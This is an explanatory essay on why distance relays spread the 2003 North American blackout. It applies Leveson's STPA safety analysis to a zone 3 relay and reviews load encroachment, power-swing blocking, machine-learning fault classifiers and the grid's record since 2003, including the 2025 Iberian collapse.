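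Grids that did not black out would be useful evidence too. Perrow complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Before 2003, some regions had stopped using zone 3 on their main lines and others had kept it. If both groups faced similar overloads but cascades spread only where zone 3 remained, its long reach would explain more of the spread than the grid's complexity does.

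## Leveson: accidents in which no component fails

Explaining the cascade by the relays' reach is close to the view of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of Perrow's critics. She thinks investigators too often look for a broken part or a person who made a mistake, when every part may have met its requirements and the requirements themselves may have been unsafe.

### Reliability and safety

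A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it does not cause losses that people find unacceptable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers confuse the two. Reliability and safety often go together, since a breaker that sticks is both unreliable and dangerous. But a component that reliably meets its specification can still contribute to an unacceptable loss if the specification is wrong for the conditions.

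Suppose a stressed grid brings the apparent impedance into the trip zones of 14 relays, the same number that opened Sammis-Star and the thirteen lines after it. If each relay independently does what its settings prescribe 99.9 percent of the time, the probability that all 14 lines trip is 0.999 to the power of 14, or about 98.6 percent. Increasing each relay's reliability to 99.99 percent raises the probability of the full cascade to about 99.9 percent.

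Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect accidents of this kind in a handbook for engineers. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The state's car ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them and drivers could not drive them off at the other end. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device had worked, but they had all responded to the same harmless condition, much like the zone 3 relays in Ohio and Michigan.

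The handbook's Mars Polar Lander example is closer to what happens inside a single relay. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, yet the software requirements did not include them. The software treated one as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), writes of components "independently working as designed (as intended)". This wording equates the two, but on August 14, 2003, the Sammis-Star relay operated as set and yet, on a plain reading of NERC's definition, not as intended. One could therefore say that a component did fail. Leveson's argument still holds, because the flaw was in what the setting required of the relay, and calling the trip a misoperation does not identify anything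 in the relay to repair.

### The explosion at Moerdijk

The 2026 paper's main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The plant disposed of waste gas through a flare, but when the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

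The system that closed the outlet responded to a local measurement and protected the flare, but raised the pressure in the reactor. A relay does something similar when it protects one line by shifting its power onto another.

The plant's designers had also once been right that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though without an explosion. A relay setting can likewise go out of date when the grid around it changes.

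Moerdijk is an imperfect example of an accident in which parts work properly and people make no mistakes, because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots and the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson traces these errors to decisions made at higher levels. The operators had not been trained to start up the plant, the control system gave them little help during a start-up, and no safety expert had reviewed their instructions.

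### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as enforcing constraints on a system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. In this model, accidents happen when people, machines and their surroundings interact in a way that violates a constraint. A broken part is only one possible cause.

A controller enforces a constraint through a loop. It issues a control action, the process responds, and sensors send back information about the result. The controller then chooses its next action by applying a control algorithm to its process model, which represents the current state of the process. A human operator keeps this model in their head, while a computer may store it in a few variables. If the model does not match the actual process, a controller that is working correctly can issue a dangerous command.

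Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model "beliefs", a metaphor when applied to a relay. A zone 3 relay's process model contains only whether the apparent impedance is inside the circle and how long it has been there.

Control loops also form a hierarchy. An engineer controls a relay by choosing its setting, a company controls the engineer through its criteria, and regulators control the company through rules and inspections. An analyst using STAMP asks the same questions at every level, including what each controller must prevent and what information it needs.

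### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method for finding such problems before an accident. The handbook explains it using an aircraft's automatic brakes.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One example is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground.
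2. Draw the control structure, with each controller, its commands and its feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. Automatic braking during a normal takeoff is unsafe, for instance.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe command might not take effect. The brakes might not engage on landing because the wheel speed briefly reads zero during a skid, which the controller takes to mean that the aircraft has stopped.

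Engineers then turn the results into constraints. The handbook advises against naming a particular solution too early, because that can hide better ones.

### An STPA analysis of a zone 3 relay

The following illustrative analysis does not come from a published study. It uses the invented 345 kV line from station A to station B, with a second line continuing to C, to examine when the relay at A should not give the command "trip the line".

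The two losses to prevent are injury or damage from a short circuit and a widespread loss of power. The corresponding hazards are that the grid may keep feeding a short circuit for too long, or may have too few lines in service for the power that is flowing.

The relay at A is at the bottom of the control structure. It commands one breaker, and its only feedback is the voltage and current at its own end of the line. The owner's protection engineer, one level up, chooses the setting and learns about its effects from fault records and misoperation reports. Bodies such as NERC coordinate the owners. The relay at B is on the same level as the relay at A, and in this example no communications channel connects them. Leveson and Thomas note that controllers working in parallel can act quickly but may rely on assumptions about each other. The zone 3 delay relies on one such assumption, that the relay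 at B will have cleared any fault on its own line before the delay ends.

| Kind of unsafe action | "Trip the line" from the relay at A | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The relay does not trip while a short circuit between B and C persists because a breaker at B has stuck | Short circuit stays connected |
| Given when harmful | The relay trips while the line carries heavy load at low voltage, no short circuit exists and neighbouring lines have no spare capacity | Too few lines in service |
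| Wrong timing or order | The relay trips before the relay at B has had time to clear a fault beyond B | Too few lines in service |
| Wrong timing or order | The relay trips after the fault has already damaged equipment or thrown generators out of step | Short circuit stays connected |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply | None |

The last kind does not apply because a trip is a single command with no duration. The breaker stays open until someone or something closes it, so if the line stays out of service too long, the problem lies with the separate close command.

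The handbook requires each entry to describe the true state of the system, whatever the controller's process model contains. The entry for the harmful trip must therefore state that no short circuit exists.

The relay makes the harmful trip because its process model equates low apparent impedance with a fault. On the invented line, a load of 1,200 MVA at 85 percent voltage and a load angle of 45 degrees causes such a trip, even though the relay measures voltage and current accurately.

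According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model can be wrong because the controller receives incorrect feedback, misinterprets correct feedback, or receives feedback late or never, or because the design does not provide it. The relay misinterprets a correct measurement of load as a sign of a fault, and it gets no signal about whether a breaker at B has stuck. An engineer could therefore change how the relay interprets its measurements or give it more information.

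The engineer who chose the reach may have had an inaccurate model too, perhaps one that assumed normal voltage. Years without a blackout would have done little to correct it.

The handbook derives a constraint by inverting an unsafe action. For the relay, the constraint is that it must not trip the line for a load the line can safely carry in an emergency, even at the lowest voltage and largest load angle the emergency can produce.

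Inverting "not given" produces another constraint, that the relay must trip for every short circuit between B and C that other devices fail to clear. The two can conflict. Station C is 80 ohms from A, so the circle must reach at least 80 ohms, even ignoring current that other lines feed into the fault. At 85 percent voltage and 45 degrees, a zone with that reach trips at

S = 293² / (80 × cos 40°) ≈ 1,400 MVA

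If the line must carry 1,200 MVA in these conditions, any reach from 80 to 93 ohms satisfies both constraints. If it must carry 1,500 MVA, no circular zone satisfies both. STPA exposes this conflict but does not determine which constraint to relax.

The bodies that coordinate settings among owners need their own constraint, which is that no foreseeable emergency must make different owners' relays disconnect healthy equipment one after another. To enforce it, they need every owner's settings and a common set of emergency conditions to test them against.

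Checking each device separately would not be enough. In 2003, generator relays and load shedding were poorly coordinated and acted in the wrong order, a fault that someone can find only by comparing both owners' settings.

STAMP describes the 2003 relays better than Perrow's idea of an unforeseeable interaction does, because engineers already knew that a long zone 3 reach was dangerous and nobody above the relays' owners enforced a common limit. Since engineers already knew of the danger, probably nobody needed STPA to find it.

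### Published studies of power systems

Three published applications of STPA to power systems concern cyberattacks and household electricity use. None of them analyses a historical relay cascade.

Friedberg and colleagues developed STPA-SafeSec, which analyses safety and security together. According to Khan and Madnick's *Cybersafety*, its main contribution is to link the abstract control structure to physical components, for which analysts then define security constraints. This is more an advance in method than a finding about the grid.

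Khan and Madnick examined an industrial power plant with a 21 MW gas turbine, which supplied about 60 percent of its site's electricity. They found that unsafe commands from a compromised automatic voltage regulator, the device that controls the generator's voltage, could destroy the generator within seconds. A relay costing about $6,000 could prevent the loss of a turbo-generator worth about $11 million, along with several million dollars in repairs and lost revenue. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Protecting our energy infrastructure* reports that this work also found a weakness in a system's reliance on software, instead of mechanical devices, to keep turbines from spinning out of control.

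The recommended relay would protect the plant's own machine. Khan and Madnick define unacceptable losses from the point of view of the main stakeholder or "mission owner". An analyst working for the whole grid would also have to consider when that relay might disconnect a healthy generator, so the same method could lead to a different setting.

Karatzas and Chassiakos (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Analysis in Complex Systems*, studied a proposed system that shifts the use of household appliances to relieve the grid. Their scenarios include a scheduling program that uses a higher capacity limit than the real one, and one that wrongly treats a request as rejected and schedules the same appliance twice. Like the zone 3 relay, these programs follow their rules but have an inaccurate model of the situation. The study shows that STPA can find such errors in a design,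 but it does not test the results against a real incident.

### Leveson's disagreement with Perrow

Leveson and colleagues credit Perrow with showing that complexity and coupling make a design riskier, but they reject the idea that accidents are therefore inevitable in particular industries. Perrow's chart places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining is relatively low on the chart but has always been dangerous.

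They also cite chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, a category Perrow classes as simple and loosely coupled. This seems unfair, because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

A stronger criticism is that the chart leaves out how much harm an accident could do. Bakeries and refineries both transform materials, but a refinery can release far more energy or poison. Risk depends on the severity of an accident as well as its likelihood, and complexity is a poor guide to severity.

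Leveson and colleagues also object to giving a whole industry one position on Perrow's chart, because engineers largely decide how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and limits how they interact. Perrow concedes in a footnote that he may have inferred coupling partly from how often accidents happened, which would make his argument circular.

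They separate the natural properties of a process from the design of its controls, a useful distinction for the grid. When a line opens, its power moves to other lines almost instantly, and no relay setting can change that. Whether a relay on the next line trips a second later is a design decision, and a shorter reach can loosen this part of the coupling.

According to Leveson and colleagues, redundancy and protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. They prefer to remove hazards. This is only sometimes possible on a grid. Nobody can remove lightning, but FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees. They also accept that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. On a grid, looser coupling may mean paying for lines that run at about half capacity on most days.

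### Likelihood and the analyst's judgement

STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. Karatzas and Chassiakos concede that the method gives them no practical or reliable way to assess each unsafe action or safeguard they list. That matters to an engineer with a limited budget, who has to decide which to address first.

Leveson argues that risk should depend on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not on the probability of failures. The handbook adds that failure probabilities assume random events, which doesn't hold for software or people. It cites an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

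This reply works for the relay's response, which is not random, but less well for choosing the reach. When the constraints conflict, as they do on the invented line at 1,500 MVA, the engineer needs some idea of how often breakers stick and how often loads get that high. The cost threshold for tripping depends on the same probabilities.

Some decisions need only a rough estimate. Khan and Madnick's $6,000 relay is worth buying if it has more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of preventing the loss of the turbo-generator over the relay's lifetime. This estimate leaves out any other losses the relay might prevent and the cost of any needless trips it might cause.

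The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2013) acknowledged in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that people had been applying STPA without a rigorous procedure. His thesis gives the method a mathematical structure and ways to automate parts of the work, including a check for conflicting requirements. The later STPA handbook states that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete.

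That completeness does not extend to the situations an analyst considers. If the analyst leaves out low voltage, the table will not include a trip caused by it. The choice of losses matters even more. If the owner of the line from A to B counts only injury and damage from short circuits as losses, the analysis will omit the harmful zone 3 trip.

### Hindsight

Filling in the relay table is easy after the blackout, so a fairer test is whether STPA finds a problem before the analysts know about it. Leveson describes one such test from 2022, which compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The test used the design of a fertilizer plant that had a costly incident after it went into service. Separate expert teams applied the two methods without knowing about the incident, using only the information available before it.

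The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to cut off a seal gas valve when another part of the plant tripped, which had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found the causes and the corrections with less than half the people and time.

This is good evidence against the charge of hindsight, but it comes from one plant, and the researchers apparently included Thomas, the handbook's co-author. Leveson gives the HAZOP team's total actions but not the STPA team's, so it is hard to judge how many less useful warnings the STPA team produced along with the right one.

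The handbook claimed in 2018 that STPA found everything the older methods did, and more, in every comparison. Leveson was more cautious in 2026, when she wrote that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that the STPA teams in the published ones often lacked experience. Their inexperience may explain some poor results, but it also suggests that the method takes considerable skill.

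### A grid with many owners

The published studies cover one plant and a system for household appliances, a tiny part of what an analysis of the whole eastern North American grid would have to include. Even for a single relay, there can be too many situations to list. If its table included whether each of 20 nearby lines was in service, it would need about a million combinations.

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad controllers and adding detail only where necessary. Thomas devotes a chapter to scaling and gives methods for simplifying tables and generating them automatically. These methods should help with zone 3, because one general rule can apply to many relays. They may help less with a cascade whose course depends on which lines are already out.

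Divided ownership of the grid is harder to simplify. The handbook suggests drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers can control. An owner who does this leaves out the neighbours' relays. An analyst can include those relays but may have no authority to change their settings. A STAMP analysis can also include regulators in the control structure, as Leveson did with the Dutch authorities at Moerdijk, but including them does not give them new powers.

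MIT CAMS, a cybersecurity research group at MIT, points out that Khan and Madnick's approach would raise utilities' operating costs and that their study does not consider how the approach would fit with existing regulation. Part of the cost of a coordinated check of relay settings would fall on owners whose own customers might never notice the benefit.

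## Could a relay have known better, and would waiting have helped?

A coordinated check of relay settings helps only if better settings exist. If an overload and a short circuit produce the same voltage and current at the relay, no setting can distinguish them, and the relay needs information from elsewhere. If the measurements differ, the problem is the relay's rule, because the relay already has the information it needs.

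The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote that the Sammis-Star relay "could no longer differentiate" the overload from a distant three-phase fault, a short circuit across all three of the line's conductors. The relay as set could not distinguish them because it treated every impedance inside its circle alike, but the voltage and current it measured may have contained enough information to do so.

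### The angle of the load

On the invented 345 kV line, a load of 1,200 MVA at 85 percent voltage and a load angle of 45 degrees has an apparent impedance of 72 ohms, with about 51 ohms each of resistance and reactance. In a short circuit at the same reactance, the wire would have only about 4 ohms of resistance, so the arc would have to add about 46 ohms to reach the same impedance. In NERC's example, an arc stretched by wind for a second adds about 10 ohms, or 21 if current from the other end of the line doubles the effect. The overload and the fault are therefore far apart on the diagram, although both are inside the circle.

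Many digital relays have a load encroachment function that uses this gap by removing the part of the trip zone around normal load angles. In NERC's example, this lets a line with a 150-ohm zone 3 carry 3,000 amperes at 85 percent voltage and a 30-degree load angle, up from about 1,970 with the full circular zone. Where the cut is deepest, the relay still detects a three-phase fault with 43.8 ohms of arc resistance, about twice the worst arc in the example.

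The function stops working abruptly at its boundary, which NERC recommends placing between 35 and 45 degrees. If the boundary on the invented line is at 40 degrees, a load at 39 degrees must be much heavier to trip the relay than a load at 41 degrees, which trips it at about 1,190 MVA. The load at 45 degrees would still trip it. On August 14, 2003, the highest angle NERC observed before the unstable swing between Michigan and Ontario was about 30 degrees. A boundary at 40 degrees would probably have covered the steady overloads in Ohio, though NERC warns against assuming that future disturbances will stay below 30.

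The relay also cannot measure two quantities that affect its reading, the resistance of a fault and the current entering the far end of the line, according to *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025). A fault with enough resistance can therefore look like load, and NERC advises using load encroachment only on medium and long lines, where arc resistance matters less.

### Imbalance between the phases

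In normal operation the three phases carry equal currents, each a third of a cycle apart. Relays can calculate two measures of imbalance:

I₀ = (I_a + I_b + I_c) / 3

I₂ = (I_a + a²I_b + aI_c) / 3

Here *a* is a rotation of 120 degrees. Both measures are zero when the currents are balanced, and both can rise sharply when a fault involves only one or two conductors. A large imbalance is therefore good evidence of a fault, but balanced currents are much less informative because they occur in both a balanced overload and a three-phase fault.

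Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested a detector that used only imbalance. They ran it on 20-millisecond windows from recordings of 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double-circuit line. With a threshold meant to give at most one false alarm per 1,000 fault-free windows, the detector missed 7.4 percent of the windows with one conductor shorted to ground and 98.6 percent of those with a three-phase fault. Letting zone 3 trip only on imbalance would prevent trips like Sammis-Star's, but would remove nearly all backup for three-phase faults.

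### The speed of the change

A power swing is harder to recognise than a steady overload, because its impedance can pass through the exact point that marks a three-phase fault. IEEE PSRC's *Power Swing and Out-of-Step Considerations on Transmission Lines* (2005) derives the path for two groups of generators with equal voltages, joined by one line:

Z = ½ (Z_S + Z_L + Z_R) × (1 − j cot(δ/2)) − Z_S

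Z_L is the impedance of the line, Z_S and Z_R are the impedances of the grid behind each end, and δ is the angle between the two groups. Suppose Z_L is 40 ohms and the other two are 20 ohms each. When δ reaches 180 degrees, the cotangent is zero and the relay measures 40 − 20 = 20 ohms, the same as for a short circuit halfway along the line.

The two events differ in how the impedance gets there. In a fault it jumps, and the relay's own filtering takes about a cycle to follow. In a swing it moves gradually, because heavy rotors need time to change position. Power-swing blocking therefore adds two boundaries outside the trip zones and times the passage between them. If the passage takes longer than a preset time, the relay blocks its trip zones. The time available, in cycles, is

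T = (δ_inner − δ_outer) × f / (360 × f_slip)

where f is the grid's frequency and f_slip is the speed of the swing in cycles per second. With boundaries at 90 and 120 degrees, a 60 Hz grid and a 5 Hz swing, T is one cycle, or 17 milliseconds. If heavy load leaves room for only 10 degrees between the boundaries, T falls to a third of a cycle, less than the filter needs to follow a fault.

*Simplifying PRC-026 Compliance With Practical Solutions* (2019) describes several real lines whose large trip zones left too little space before the load region. The setting also depends on the impedance of the surrounding grid. IEEE PSRC notes that this impedance can change drastically during a major disturbance, just when the right value is needed.

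Even with enough room, the timer can miss the first swing. In *Power-Swing Blocking Scheme Based on Continuous and Higher-Order Incremental Quantities*, Johansson, Xing and colleagues (2026) simulated two parallel 220 kV lines with a fault on one of them. When breakers cleared the fault, the impedance measured on the healthy line was sometimes already inside the boundaries, so the timer had no crossing to measure. In one case with a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency much as a generator does, a standard relay tripped the healthy line in under 10 milliseconds.

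Their remedy uses only local measurements. The relay compares the current with its values one and two cycles earlier. The resulting second-order difference jumps when a fault begins, settles, and jumps again when the fault clears. The second jump starts the blocking. The remedy worked in the cases they present, but these come from a small model with one pair of lines.

How fast the impedance changes is a poor guide to whether a line is overloaded, because load often arrives in steps during a cascade. If the loss of Dale-West Canton brought Sammis-Star's impedance into the circle, that last change was about as fast as one caused by a fault, though much smaller. A slowly growing load can trigger the blocking by accident, which engineers try to prevent because a blocked relay might then fail to trip for a real fault.

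| Local signal | Steady overload | Power swing | Three-phase fault | Fault on one or two conductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the impedance | About 30° to 45° | Changes throughout | Near 85°, lower with an arc | Near 85°, lower with an arc |
| Movement of the impedance | Slow, or in small steps | Gradual | Large jump | Large jump |
| Imbalance | None | Usually none | None | Present |

For the steady overloads in Ohio, the angle between voltage and current was probably enough to distinguish an overload from a fault, which suggests that the problem was the rule the relays followed. The case for this is weaker for the swings that followed in Michigan, and weakest for the few lines whose backup protection must reach so far that arcing faults and emergency loads produce overlapping readings.

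### What distant measurements add

Distant measurements can supply information the relay at A lacks, such as the state of the breaker at B or the load on neighbouring lines. Synchrophasors are voltage and current measurements with a common time stamp, so a computer can compare phase angles across a whole region. *Distributed Control With Local and Wide-Area Measurements for Mitigation of Cascading Outages* (Zweigle and Blood, 2014) combines synchrophasors with the relays' own readings.

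In Zweigle and Blood's scheme, each relay tracks the path of the impedance it measures. A fast, direct move toward the line's own impedance suggests a fault, and a slow, winding approach suggests an overload. They write that this distinction "is not perfect", so the relay falls back on its ordinary rule when the path is unclear. If it detects an overload, it signals to a regional controller that a trip is pending.

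The controller then estimates how much each available action would relieve the line:

change in line flow = sensitivity × change in load

If the sensitivity is 0.6, for example, disconnecting 100 MW of customers takes 60 MW off the line. The controller chooses the smallest single load cut that removes the overload. If none is large enough, it takes the most effective step, measures again and repeats. It can also relax a relay's setting temporarily to let a disturbance pass. The aim is similar to that of Hines and Talukdar's goal-sharing agents, but here the relays also report whether they are about to trip.

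Zweigle and Blood tested the controls on a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid and report that the controls worked against cascading outages. But the simulated relays timed how long the power on a line stayed above a limit. They did not have to use impedance to tell an overload from a fault, so the test provides little evidence that relays can make this distinction, on which the rest depends.

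### Classifiers trained on examples

Recent studies train programs on simulated examples to tell faults from power swings. Bera, Pani and Patel (2026), in *Multi-Library Feature Engineering and Statistically Validated Classification for Power Swing Detection*, used 4,845 cases from one relay on a nine-bus model: 1,320 faults, 1,320 faults during a swing and 2,205 swings alone. The best classifier separated the three groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each group) of 99.98 percent. It needs one cycle of voltage and current after each event, about 17 milliseconds, before it can decide.

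The classifier was less accurate at telling stable swings from unstable ones, at 97.97 percent. It labelled about 45 out of 1,170 stable swings, nearly 4 percent, as unstable. A relay that tripped on that label would disconnect lines during swings from which the grid would have recovered. Bera and colleagues also tested under ideal conditions, without measurement noise.

Oelhaf and colleagues trained detectors on synchronised measurements from eight relay locations. Under the same limit on false alarms as the imbalance detector, a model built from decision trees missed 0.007 percent of the windows in which a fault had fully developed. Its median delay was 1.3 milliseconds, and 95 percent of its detections came within 2.4 milliseconds, excluding communication delays and the time the breaker takes to operate.

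The model's low false-alarm rate is less reassuring when counted by event. In 11.3 percent of the simulated faults, the model signalled a fault at least once after the real one had cleared. A stricter threshold cut this to 0.2 percent, but the model then missed about 1.6 percent of the developed-fault windows, so training has not removed the trade-off between dependability and security.

A classifier's performance may also depend on where it was trained. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, trained a neural network at each of eight relays on a simulated 110 kV grid and tested it at the others. The average false-alarm rate rose from 8.8 to 34.1 percent, and reached about 91 percent for the worst pair of relays. The F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, hardly changed,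 because the network also missed fewer faults. The network was deliberately basic and missed 40 percent of fault windows even at its own relay, so better models may transfer better.

None of these studies tests whether a relay can tell a balanced overload at low voltage from a distant three-phase fault, which was the problem at Sammis. They also aim for decisions within milliseconds, while a zone 3 relay waits a second or more and could use all of that time to decide. The results make it plausible that a program could do better than the relay's circular trip region, but the simple angle test is still the better-supported remedy for steady overloads.

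### How long the lines could have waited

A relay that had recognised the overload would have left the line in service, and the line's conductors would have kept heating. The task force estimated that the lines could have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes. It argued that if this stage had lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, people might have seen the problem and shed load.

The estimate is based mainly on the Dale-West Canton line, which carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes. Heating in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the line produced roughly 2.6 to 3.2 times the heat it would at its rating. The task force's simulation put Perry-Ashtabula at 130 percent, which would produce about 1.7 times the heat at its normal rating, so that line should last longer.

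But as the earlier tree contacts showed, a line over an overgrown stretch can fail even below its rating, so some lines might have lasted only minutes. Aluminium that stays too hot also anneals, which permanently weakens it, so the extra time could damage a line even if it never touched anything. That damage seems worth accepting to avoid a blackout, provided someone uses the extra time to act.

FirstEnergy's operators give some reason for doubt, because they shed no load in the hour between the first of those tree contacts and the loss of Sammis-Star. But they did not suspect that their alarms had failed until after 15:44, which left them little more than 20 minutes with a more accurate picture. Another 15 minutes might have been enough, but nothing they did that afternoon shows that it would have been.

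Automatic load shedding needs far less time. According to the task force, undervoltage schemes typically begin to act at 89 to 92 percent of normal voltage, after a delay of several seconds. Its modelling indicates that such a scheme in northeast Ohio might have acted by the time East Lima-Fostoria Central tripped at 16:09:06, when the voltage there was 80 percent of normal. But a zone 3 relay with a delay of one or two seconds can trip before the load shedding starts. NERC similarly says that special protection schemes generally need seconds to act, while operators need 15 minutes.

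The most credible counterfactual is therefore that the cascade might have stopped in Ohio if the relays had waited perhaps ten seconds and automatic load shedding had been installed. Changing the relays alone could not have stopped it.

### Splitting the grid in advance

The task force concluded from simulations that schemes to separate regions in advance would have failed that day. That is a reason not to rely on a last-minute split once the surge had formed, but it has little bearing on whether the lines in Ohio should have stayed in service several minutes earlier.

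It does conflict somewhat with advice that IEEE PSRC published a year later. The working group recommends blocking relays during swings and letting dedicated devices split the grid at preselected points if a swing becomes unstable. Each side should then have roughly enough generation for its load. To choose the points, engineers have to simulate many possible disturbances, and the group concedes that they can never be certain they have considered them all.

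Blocking without a planned split could have made August 14 worse in some places. At Homer City, for example, if the relays had detected the swing and not tripped, they would have delayed the split that helped contain the cascade, with unknown results.

### What a replay would have to include

The task force's model started from the state of the grid at 16:05:50 and advanced in quarter-cycle steps of 1/240 of a second. It closely matched the recorded flows and voltages until 16:10:40. Conclusions that depend on this period are better supported than those about how people and power lines would have behaved later.

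| Claim about August 14 | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Some Ohio lines were overloaded before they tripped, and the lines into eastern Michigan were not | Simulation checked against recordings |
| Undervoltage load shedding might have acted by 16:09:06 | Simulation |
| Schemes to separate regions would have been ineffective | Simulation |
| Overloaded lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes | Judgement, supported by one line's history |
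| The grid would have settled again after each later ground fault | Judgement, supported by the recorded flows in Ohio |
| Operators would have used the extra time | Judgement |

A simulated replay of the afternoon could test much of the lower half of the table. Every run would start from the same state, but the relays would differ. Some runs would use the original relays, some would add load encroachment, and others would delay zone 2 and zone 3 trips by 10 seconds or 15 minutes. Each version would need runs with and without automatic load shedding. The simulation would also have to calculate conductor temperature and sag for a range of winds and tree clearances, and vary how long operators take to act.

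Hasan, Chhokra and colleagues describe a tool of roughly this kind in *A Simulation Testbed for Cascade Analysis*. It lets the user change the delays of zones 2 and 3 and introduce failures at chosen moments. Their demonstration uses a 14-bus grid in which every line is 16 kilometres long, so using the tool to study Ohio would require a far larger model.

Engineers could test the relays separately by feeding the voltages and currents from the replay, mixed with simulated three-phase faults at the same locations, into real devices and trained classifiers. If load-encroachment logic distinguished the replayed conditions from the faults in nearly all cases, the measurements available to relays in 2003 were sufficient, but the relays lacked a rule to use them. If the grid still collapsed in most runs with this logic but without load shedding, better relays would have changed the outcome much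 less than the task force hoped.

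## Has rewriting the settings worked? The record since 2003

Engineers changed their relays without waiting for a simulated replay. NERC's standard *Transmission Relay Loadability* made load limits for line relays mandatory in North America.

If a bad specification caused the relay trips of 2003, correcting it should have made similar cascades rarer. Perrow argues that such accidents are built into the grid, in which case new kinds should have appeared.

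### Misoperation rates

NERC tracks a misoperation rate for each region, which ReliabilityFirst defines as the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) reported that misoperation counts, rates and impact were all falling. In MRO's region, the rate fell to nearly 6 percent in 2024, the lowest in six years, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected a similar rate for 2025.

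Incorrect settings have long been among the leading causes of misoperations that owners report, along with relay and communication failures. Oak Ridge's *NERC MISOPS* found that most misoperations involve line protection and that a significant number involve microprocessor relays, which allow the most elaborate settings.

The misoperation rate is a poor test of the new load limits because it mostly reflects ordinary days. On a day without heavy load, a zone 3 relay with excessive reach behaves just like one with proper reach. Suppose a region's protection operates 2,000 times a year and 120 of those operations are wrong, a rate of 6 percent. A cascade with 14 needless line trips would raise the rate to only 6.7 percent. A stormy year with 1,000 additional correct operations would cut it to 4 percent, even if no relay had improved.

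The latest annual review is also favourable, with reservations. NERC's *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025*, a release on the 2026 State of Reliability report, describes measurable improvements but also new risks that leave less margin for error. One of these risks, according to Utility Dive's coverage of the review, is that the forced outage rate of conventional power plants was 9.2 percent in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8 percent in the past. With fewer plants in reserve, a needless trip does more harm, even if such trips become less frequent.

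The number of large blackouts is also weak evidence of whether the new settings have worked. The two great blackouts of the American Northeast came 38 years apart, in 1965 and 2003. At that rate, the chance of none in the following 23 years would be about 55 percent even if nobody had changed a setting.

The West did have a large cascade on September 8, 2011, which cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Early in the sequence, relays disconnected two overloaded transformers in California's Coachella Valley. Their owner had set the relays to trip not far above the transformers' emergency rating, which left operators very little time to relieve the overload. This was much the same mistake as at Sammis-Star, but in a different kind of relay.

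### How high voltage spread across Spain

On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, cutting off more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published its final report on March 20, 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Power plants in Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high, whereas in Ohio in 2003, relays had opened lines that carried too much current at too low a voltage.

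Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains why each disconnection raised the voltage further. A line's capacitance supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, while its inductance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current:

net reactive power supplied = B × V² − 3 × X × I²

B and X depend on the line's construction and length. Suppose a 400 kV line supplies 60 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power) at normal voltage and has an X of 30 ohms. At 1,000 amperes its inductance absorbs 90 Mvar, so the line draws 30 Mvar from the grid. At 500 amperes it absorbs 22.5 Mvar, so the line feeds 37.5 Mvar into the grid. Surplus reactive power raises the voltage. When a power plant trips, the current falls in the lines that carried its output, and the voltage rises.

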